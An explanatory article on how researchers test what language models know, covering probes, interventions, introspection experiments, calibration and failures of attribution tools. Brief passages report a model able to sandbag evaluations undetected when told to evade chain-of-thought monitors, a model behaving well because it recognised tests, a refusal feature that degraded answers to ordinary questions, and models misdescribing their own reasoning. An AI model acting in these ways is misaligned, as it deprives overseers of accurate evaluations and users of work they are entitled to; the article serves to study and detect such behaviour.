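# How people can find out what an AI model knows, explain its new behaviours, and tell non-specialists

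## What it means for a model to know something, and why people cannot see it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, a very large collection of simple arithmetic units. Many programs that recognise images or play chess and Go are also neural networks. These networks contain knowledge that no programmer wrote into them. Interpretability is the research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. People use it to investigate what a model knows, where a new behaviour came from, or what knowledge the model contains that they do not yet have.

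### How a network comes to hold knowledge

A model does its arithmetic in units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. For two inputs, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where f is the function, the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is another adjustable number. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer works on what the layers below it have computed, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. The numbers each layer computes are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

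Training sets the weights. They start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After enough text, the network predicts well, and the weights contain whatever it needed to do so, from grammar to capital cities. Engineers write the rule for adjusting the weights but not the rules that the weights end up following. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual result as a web of connections too dense for a person to decipher.

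OpenAI's researchers have built a small example in which people can read the rule a model follows. In the programming language Python, a string of text must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers trained a model on Python code while forcing most of its weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then removed everything this task did not need. What remained works in four steps. The model first records single and double marks in separate channels. Two neurons in the lowest layer then turn these records into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. Higher up, an attention operation (the part of a language model that carries information from one place in the text to another) skips the words in between, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The model then predicts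 the matching mark. This circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and deleting its few connections makes the model fail at the task.

Ordinary models are far more complicated, because each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to do several unrelated jobs, though researchers dispute how interpretable single neurons are. Researchers therefore often look at many neurons together. If a layer had two neurons, their activations would be the coordinates of a point on a flat map. The activations of several thousand neurons are the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called the activation space. Many properties seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the property is present. A feature is a pattern of activations, often such a direction, that represents one property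 of the input or of the model's processing.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the idea with a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responds to text that names or describes the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. It reaches its strongest values only for that bridge, so it is not called a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

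### Emergent behaviour

Training also produces emergent behaviours, meaning behaviours that nobody designed or directly trained for and that appear as developers scale up, train or deploy a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which named large general-purpose models "foundation models", describes emergent behaviour in much the same way, as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

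For example, Claude writes one word at a time, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that it plans rhymes ahead. The researchers had set out to show that it did not. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line that ended in "habit".

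Many papers use "emergent" more narrowly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the most common definition, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite a standard example, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues object to calling this emergence, because in complexity science a property is emergent when a new and much shorter description of the system still predicts what it will do. The equations of fluid flow, for example, predict how a fluid moves without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden jump, and a jump in a test score doesn't show whether anything inside the network has reorganised.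 The objection is fair, and it is a reason to look inside the network. But someone who has to explain a surprising behaviour needs a name for it before knowing what changed in the model, and the broader sense works better for that.

### Three grades of knowing

"The model knows X" can mean at least three things, each with its own test. X is *present* if someone can read it from the model's activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to pick out one piece of information. X is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. X is *stated* if the model can say it when asked.

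Work on the board game Othello shows why finding information in a model and showing that the model uses it require separate tests. Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves and found that they could decode the state of the board from its activations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that decoding alone does not show that a model relies on the information. Any network that predicts well will contain numbers that happen to correlate with facts about the world. Li and colleagues therefore edited the model's internal representation of the board, and its moves changed. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a similar test. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge.

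An intervention can also reveal an intermediate step in an answer. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". Anthropic's researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Evidence of this quality is still scarce for many abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports extensive behavioural evidence that models understand language, growing evidence from decoding and sparse evidence about mechanisms.

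A model can solve a problem by a method other than the one it describes. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly. When someone asks how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

A model can also hold facts that it does not state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. For each question, it paired every correct answer with every wrong one and counted the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. (Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6.) It computed the answer scores in two ways, from the model's output probabilities and from a probe on its activations. Over some 1,700 questions and three small open models, the probe's share was 40% higher on average,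 ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Because the probe learned from labelled examples, these results are evidence that the facts are present in the models, but they do not show that the models use them.

Part of the gap may come from how people ask. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without examining the models' internals. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually got it right when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, including two that ran in the reverse direction. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis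 played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. So a claim that a model can or cannot state something ought to specify which questions it was asked and how much it could reason before answering.

### The dispute over the word "know"

Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a well-known case of the same kind, a man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) notes that most philosophers have since held that knowledge requires something more, without agreeing on what.

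Whether a model knows something depends on how knowledge is defined. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions into tests and tried some of them on a small Llama model, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the claim, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. It therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires consistency with everything that follows from a belief. It does know this under a definition that requires a true belief and a sound justification, because its step-by-step explanation was correct. The researchers also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, on whether the language models of the time knew anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said they did not and 11% said they did, compared with 31% and 34%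 of the computer scientists.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model has no access to the reasons behind what it passes on, and so is at most a reliable transmitter of human reasoning. The claim is harder to defend for a program such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without seeing a human game.

The three grades are useful even if none of this is settled, because each describes the result of a test and makes no claim about minds. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly judges a model's assertions by what backs them, without reference to mental states. A reader who objects to "knows" can substitute "carries the information that". Beyond assigning a grade, somebody still has to check that X is true, and a careful tester will also ask about what follows from X, where the platypus answers went wrong.

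### What humans know and what machines know

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the situation as two overlapping circles: H for what humans know and M for what machines know. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports an early version, in which the aim was to make the circles overlap as much as possible. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a paper that Kim co-wrote, put it in set notation:

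- M ∩ H is what both know, such as the capital of Texas.
- H − M is what only humans know. Kim places here values that people care about and machines have no vocabulary for.
- M − H is machine-unique knowledge, useful knowledge that a model has and people do not.

The standard example of M − H is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised the commentators and Lee. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) says that players can explain it at length in hindsight but still do not know how to generalise it.

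The picture separates two obstacles. In the shared region, people have the concept but cannot identify it from the model's numbers. In M − H, they also lack the concept. Kim compares such concepts to the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment weaker than love and stronger than liking. It is never romantic and grows slowly. An outsider has to learn a good deal about Korean culture before the word makes sense. In *Position*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conclude that people will need new words for machine concepts, and they treat interpretability as a communication problem.

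Kim also expects the unexpected behaviour of machines to come from M − H. Some of it may, but a behaviour can also surprise people because nobody had looked for it. Planning a rhyme, for example, is something human poets do too. The limits of both circles are also hard to locate, because good doctors disagree, as Kim concedes, and a model can hold a fact that it neither uses nor states.

In *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines*, a lecture at Stanford, Kim (2023) describes a second gap, between what a machine knows and what people think it knows. She blames the tools, which may rest on wrong assumptions, not do what people expect, or try to show something beyond human understanding. Her main example is feature attribution, a set of methods that give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. People tend to read a zero as proof that the model ignores that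 part, and researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials read values near zero this way. Kim and her colleagues proved that this inference fails for several popular methods. In 2018, they had found that the pictures one such method produces for image models looked virtually the same after they randomised the model's weights, which made its predictions meaningless. Claude's account of how it does addition can create the same gap without any tool.

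### Who needs to know, and for what

Developers need to see what a model has learned so that they can oversee it and get early warning of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI gives these purposes for its interpretability work. Experts in other fields have more to gain from M − H, the knowledge that a model has and people lack. Schut and colleagues argue that a program that diagnoses cancer better than doctors is already useful, but that passing its reasons on to doctors could advance medicine. Their test case was teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of course notes, adds that when discoveries stay inside a network, people also lose the chance to understand where it fails.

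Regulators must judge AI systems they did not build. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warns that new capabilities are often hard to predict "even for developers" and that benchmark results alone are not a reliable guide to real-world risk. A regulator who has only test scores therefore needs evidence of what produced them.

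Users have to decide when to rely on an answer. Fierro and colleagues point out that people trust others partly according to what those others seem to know, but a model's tone says little about what it knows. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a model with no access to tracking data that says a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, as flatly as it would name the capital of France. The person waiting for the parcel needs to know that the model had no data to support the date, and a list of activations would not help them.

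## Testing from the outside what a model knows

Anyone who can question a model can start to find out what it knows, using what researchers call behavioural testing. The tester chooses the model's inputs and records its outputs, and needs no access to its weights or activations. The tester starts with a claim about the model and checks it on many cases, then asks the model about itself, reads the reasoning it writes before answering and compares its confidence with its accuracy. Each step can give a convincing but wrong result.

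### Stating a claim that can fail

"The model knows economics" is too vague to test, because no result would count clearly against it. A testable claim specifies the material, the form of the questions, what counts as a correct answer, how much the model may reason before answering, and the score below which the tester will abandon the claim. For example, the claim "Without reasoning first, the model can name the manufacturer of at least 90 of these 100 vehicles" fails if the model names 89 or fewer correctly.

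The questions should also be hard to answer by luck. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right. Gekhman and colleagues measured how many facts models hold without stating them. They drew their questions from a database in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. They kept only four relations, each with a single answer that is hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author. This makes a right answer better evidence of knowledge, but the result covers fewer kinds of fact. They acknowledge that their test does not check related facts, such as whether a model that names Paris as the capital also places Paris in France.

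### Varied and unseen cases

A model may be able to repeat an answer from its training text but not use it in any other way, so testers need questions the model has not seen. Changing the names and numbers in an existing question is quick, but asking about events that happened after the model's training is safer. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) did this with American football in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. Each week from November 2023 to January 2024, they gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard the season's results so far and asked them to predict the coming games. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and Bard 56.7%, compared with 60.6% for 502 people recruited online. With only nine or ten weeks of predictions from each chatbot, neither one's accuracy differed significantly from the people's.

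Small variations on a question can reveal a lot about what a model knows. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give three examples from Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. The model correctly worked out where Claire ended up in a puzzle about football players who trade positions, but it failed a nearly identical puzzle about Alice. It answered a question about income and spending correctly but got a plain sum wrong. It could say what the philosopher David Hume thought morality is based on, but when given two acts, one of them a stabbing, it could not pick out the clearly immoral one.

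In all three cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right. Nobody can ask a model every question, so everyone who uses one extrapolates like this. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses as they came in and used it to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds.

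They then used BERT's predictions of human beliefs to score eight language models on how well people could anticipate their performance. Let b be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where α sets how much weight wrong answers carry. Someone with a given α would use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a user with an α of 1 needs to be 50% sure the answer will be correct, and a user with an α of 99 needs to be 99% sure. They averaged the scores and rescaled them so that 1 was perfect. GPT-4 scored highest when α was 1, at 0.569, but lowest when α was 99, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest when α was 99, at 0.392. The difference between the models for these more cautious users is small and rests on predicted beliefs, so it is weak evidence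 for ranking them.

The reasoning behind it is more persuasive. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but a user who has seen it do multivariable calculus may assume it can do all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of questions of the three kinds, a third of the answers will be wrong, whereas someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers. Testers make the same inference, so they should keep asking easy questions after a model has passed the hard ones.

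### Asking the model about itself

The quickest test is to ask a model whether it knows something or how it arrived at an answer, but its reply can be wrong. As the first section described, Claude says it used the schoolbook method for a sum that it computed in another way. Models also sometimes claim knowledge they lack, or deny knowledge they have. Even a true self-description may show little. A model can correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training taught it to say so.

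In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model's report can depend on the internal state it describes. Outside testers could not repeat his experiments, which require access to the model's activations, but the results are a guide to how far self-reports can be trusted. Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result was a concept vector, a direction in the activation space that represents that word. He then told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered.

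Across 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported one. In one demonstration, the vector came from text in capital letters, and the model immediately reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. The timing matters because a model that had first written several sentences about shouting could have inferred the answer from them.

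To check whether the injected vectors just made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yeses did not rise. To check whether the model was reporting injections only as a way to mention the injected concept, he also tried a version in which it could name any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of the injections.

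These controls are good evidence that the reports sometimes depend on the model's internal state. They are weaker evidence that the model has an internal record of that state, rather than an impulse that shapes its answer, and Lindsey did not demonstrate such a record directly. The model may also have invented the extra detail in its reports. For example, when it called an injected thought "overly intense", the experiment could not confirm the description.

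Ordinary questions were much less effective. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised what was happening. Another experiment shows how easily a model can give a false account of its intentions. Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally said the word was an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the forced answer, the model said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it.

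How well a model reports on its internal states depends partly on its training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learned to report injected concepts, including ones absent from its training. Developers may therefore be able to make self-reports more reliable. For now, testers should treat a model's self-reports as leads to check by other means.

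### Reading the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text can show a tester that a right answer came from a wrong fact, or that the model followed a hint in the question. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and final outputs.

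However, the text may not describe what produced the answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which the way a prompt was set out pushed a model towards wrong answers about facts it knew, and the model wrote plausible justifications for those answers.

Two reports from 2026 suggest that the newest models' written reasoning is less informative than that of their predecessors. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of its reasoning can therefore go unseen, which Lindsey gives as a reason to develop methods that inspect activations directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, states that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely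 to include incriminating information.

OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, and it found no sign of coded messages in the text. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. But under pressure to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. A tester who saw only the low score and innocent-looking reasoning would conclude that Astra did not know the material.

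One simple check is to ask the same questions again with the written reasoning switched off, if the model has that option. If the model answers almost as well, it did not need the written steps, so they are weak evidence of how it reached its answers.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A model's confidence is useful if it tracks how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, the tester asks for a percentage with every answer, groups the answers by that percentage and counts how many in each group are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

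| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the questions: 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 15 = 14.5 points. The model is overconfident at every level, and a user who knows this can treat its "95%" as 80%.

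A model that said "69%" every time and got 69 of the 100 questions right would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Cash and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute accuracy, which is calibration, from relative accuracy, which is the tendency to be more confident when right. A common measure of relative accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. Like Gekhman and colleagues' score, the AUC is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer ranks higher, but here the answers are ranked by confidence and the pairs are drawn from all the questions. Ties usually count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores about 0.64, and the one that always says "69%" scores 0.5.

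In the football study, ChatGPT expected to get 67.1% of its predictions right and got 66.4%. Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. The people expected 58.7% and got 60.6%, so on average they were slightly underconfident. But large individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The typical gap between a person's expected and actual score was 15.7 points, while ChatGPT's typical weekly gap was 9.4. A model that is well calibrated on football predictions may be badly calibrated on medical questions, so testers have to measure calibration again for each kind of material.

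### How users judge a model's confidence

Most users never see a calibration table and judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the letter the model chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

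They then showed 122 people questions together with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation. Each person estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right, without seeing the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, the models' confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The people's estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. They may do so less on easier material, because the researchers had picked questions across the whole range of model confidence and the models got more than a third of them wrong. This selection does not explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the AUC does not depend on the share of wrong answers.

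In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People trusted answers less when the explanation began with words such as "I am not sure". They trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

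To see whether better wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues picked out the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the answers people chose themselves were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and recognising that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which answer is right. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

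### Absent or unexpressed

A model that fails a test may still know the answer, as Gekhman and colleagues show. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more at random. If the reference answer from the database was not among them, they added it. Another language model then marked every answer as right or wrong, and the researchers compared several ways of ranking the answers.

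Researchers asked Gemma 2, a small Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The researchers compared each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. When the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct, the right answer ranked higher in five. A probe, which reads the model's activations, ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

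Asking a model to judge proposed answers was the best outside measure for every model and type of fact in the study, so it is worth trying when a model fails to produce an answer by itself. However, Gemma was 98% sure of the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", and just as sure of "BMW Group", which was wrong. A tester who offered only the right answer would have concluded that Gemma knew it, so testers need to offer wrong answers too.

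Hidden knowledge of this kind also limits how much sampling more answers can help. Across the three models in the study, the most likely answer was right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose from 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the options. Much of the possible improvement was not achieved because the models almost never produced the answers that the probe would have chosen.

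For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. These include the 9% of questions for which the probe picked out the right answer, although a tester who saw only the sampled answers would reasonably conclude that the models knew none of these facts. The models may have known some of the remaining facts too, since the researchers tried only one simple kind of probe and another might have found more. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ in larger ones.

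When a model gets a question wrong, a tester can narrow down the reason by rewording the question, letting the model reason for longer, and asking it to judge right and wrong answers. Consistent success on any of these would be good evidence that the model already had the knowledge. If it fails all of them, the tester still cannot tell from its answers whether it lacks the fact or holds it in a form that these questions did not reveal.

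## Looking for knowledge in a model's activations

Someone who can run a model on their own computers, or who works for its developer, can look for knowledge in its activations as well as its answers. Researchers first find a pattern in the activations that correlates with the knowledge, then change the pattern to see whether the model depends on it.

### Finding a concept vector

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones as it reads them. They start by collecting true and false statements that are otherwise as alike as possible, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". If the true statements were also shorter, a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent truth might represent length instead.

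Researchers then run the model on each statement and record its activations, usually at the last word. They choose the last word because a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Paris" cannot reflect the country that comes later. They rarely know in advance which layer to use, so they record activations from several.

The simplest way to get a concept vector is to average the activations for each group of statements and subtract one average from the other. Imagine a layer that produces only two numbers. If the true statements average (1.6, 0.1) and the false ones average (−0.4, 1.1), the difference is the vector (2, −1). To score a new statement, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the vector and add the results:

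- Activations of (1.0, 0.2) score 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.8.
- Activations of (0.3, 0.9) score 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.3.

The two averages score 3.1 and −1.9, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 0.6. By that standard, the model represents the first statement as true and the second as false. A linear probe does the same arithmetic, but a training program chooses the vector and cut-off that best separate the labelled examples. The probe usually also converts the score s into a probability. Here the formula is 1/(1 + e^−(s − 0.6)), which gives 77% for the first statement and 29% for the second. The calculation is the same for real layers, which produce thousands of numbers.

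With thousands of activations and only a few hundred statements, a training program can almost always find a vector that separates its examples, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on unseen statements, which should differ from the examples in form as well as subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did badly on statements containing "not". Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a test made up of them and still miss strategic deception.

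Trying many layers can also make a useless probe look accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis tested many places without allowing for the number of tests. Similarly, a useless probe will get about half of 50 true-or-false statements right, but the best of 40 useless probes will typically get about 65% right. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the layer with one set of statements and measuring accuracy on another.

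### Checking whether the model uses it

If a probe passes these tests, the activations encode the information, but the model may still not use it. In the earlier example of a layer with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, suppose the next layer receives only the sum x₁ + 2x₂. Adding the vector (2, −1) raises x₁ by 2 and lowers x₂ by 1, so the sum stays the same. A probe with this vector could distinguish true statements from false ones perfectly, yet moving the activations along the vector would not change anything the model did afterwards.

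Real models also carry information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on tasks where a property such as verb tense didn't help, and probes could still detect that property in the activations.

The probe may also have learned the answers by itself, from activations that contain little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. To test a probe that appears to read parts of speech, researchers give every word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always belong to class 7, and train a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. The model cannot have learned them, so the second probe's accuracy measures how much a probe of this kind can memorise. If this kind of probe scores 96% on the real labels and 91% on the arbitrary ones, its success is weak evidence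 that the model has learned parts of speech. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% gives much better evidence, although it is slightly less accurate on the real labels.

Control tasks can rule out a probe that learns the distinction itself instead of reading it from the activations, but only an intervention can show that the model uses the information the probe reads. To make the model treat a false statement as true, researchers might add half of the concept vector to its activations. This turns (0.3, 0.9) into (1.3, 0.4) and raises the score from −0.3 to 2.2. To erase the distinction, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along the vector, which turns (1.0, 0.2) into (0.28, 0.56), with a score of zero. If the model treats "Paris is in Italy" as true after the first change and can no longer tell true statements from false ones after the second, its behaviour depends on the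 vector.

Any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy that the researchers did not change.

In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an intervention to show that a model had answers it was not giving. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. They then added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce, so a tester who saw only these answers might conclude that the model did not know the material. Features that detect harm had interacted with a refusal feature,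 which kept the model's attention operations from picking up the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Because that feature is the same for every question, it cannot supply the answers, so the model must have had them already.

Interventions can also show that a safety test is misleading. Nanda and colleagues describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests. It had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so the model might misbehave at a different rate if it had no idea it was being tested.

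### How earlier tools misled their users

Researchers learned to insist on these checks after several popular tools gave convincing but wrong impressions. In the 2010s, many people explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to a decision. A map for a photograph of a bird would often outline the bird, and people took this as a sign that the model had used the right part of the image. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which the first section described, Adebayo, Kim and colleagues randomised a model's weights one layer after another, starting from the output. The maps made with a method called guided backpropagation barely changed. The method was behaving much like an edge detector, which can outline a bird without having learned anything about birds.

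Randomising the weights did change simpler maps, which show how much a slight change in a pixel affects the output. This has since become a basic check on new tools. A tool that passes at least depends on what the network learned, though people may still misread its results.

Feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, has another problem that a better picture could not fix. When a method assigns part of the input a contribution of zero, the model may still be using that part. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if the contributions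 for two models added together are the sums of the contributions for each. The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond when someone changes a feature.

A model with a single input x shows how this can happen. Completeness requires the contribution of x to equal the output at x minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, and compare a model that computes x² − x with one that computes x − x². Both output 0 at the baseline and at the input, so the contribution of x is zero in both. But both models depend on x. If x rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises by 0.11 and the second's falls by 0.11. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out, such as x = 1.1 in this example.

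Researchers also wrongly assumed that finding where a model stores a fact would show them where to edit it. In causal tracing, they give a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the activations for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a place brings the answer back, they take this as evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that is also the best place to edit the fact, by editing facts at many layers. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting the best layer to edit, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little.

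Tracing can show where information passes through a model on its way to an answer, but anyone who wants to change a fact has to test the edit directly. One reason may be that a model spreads a fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

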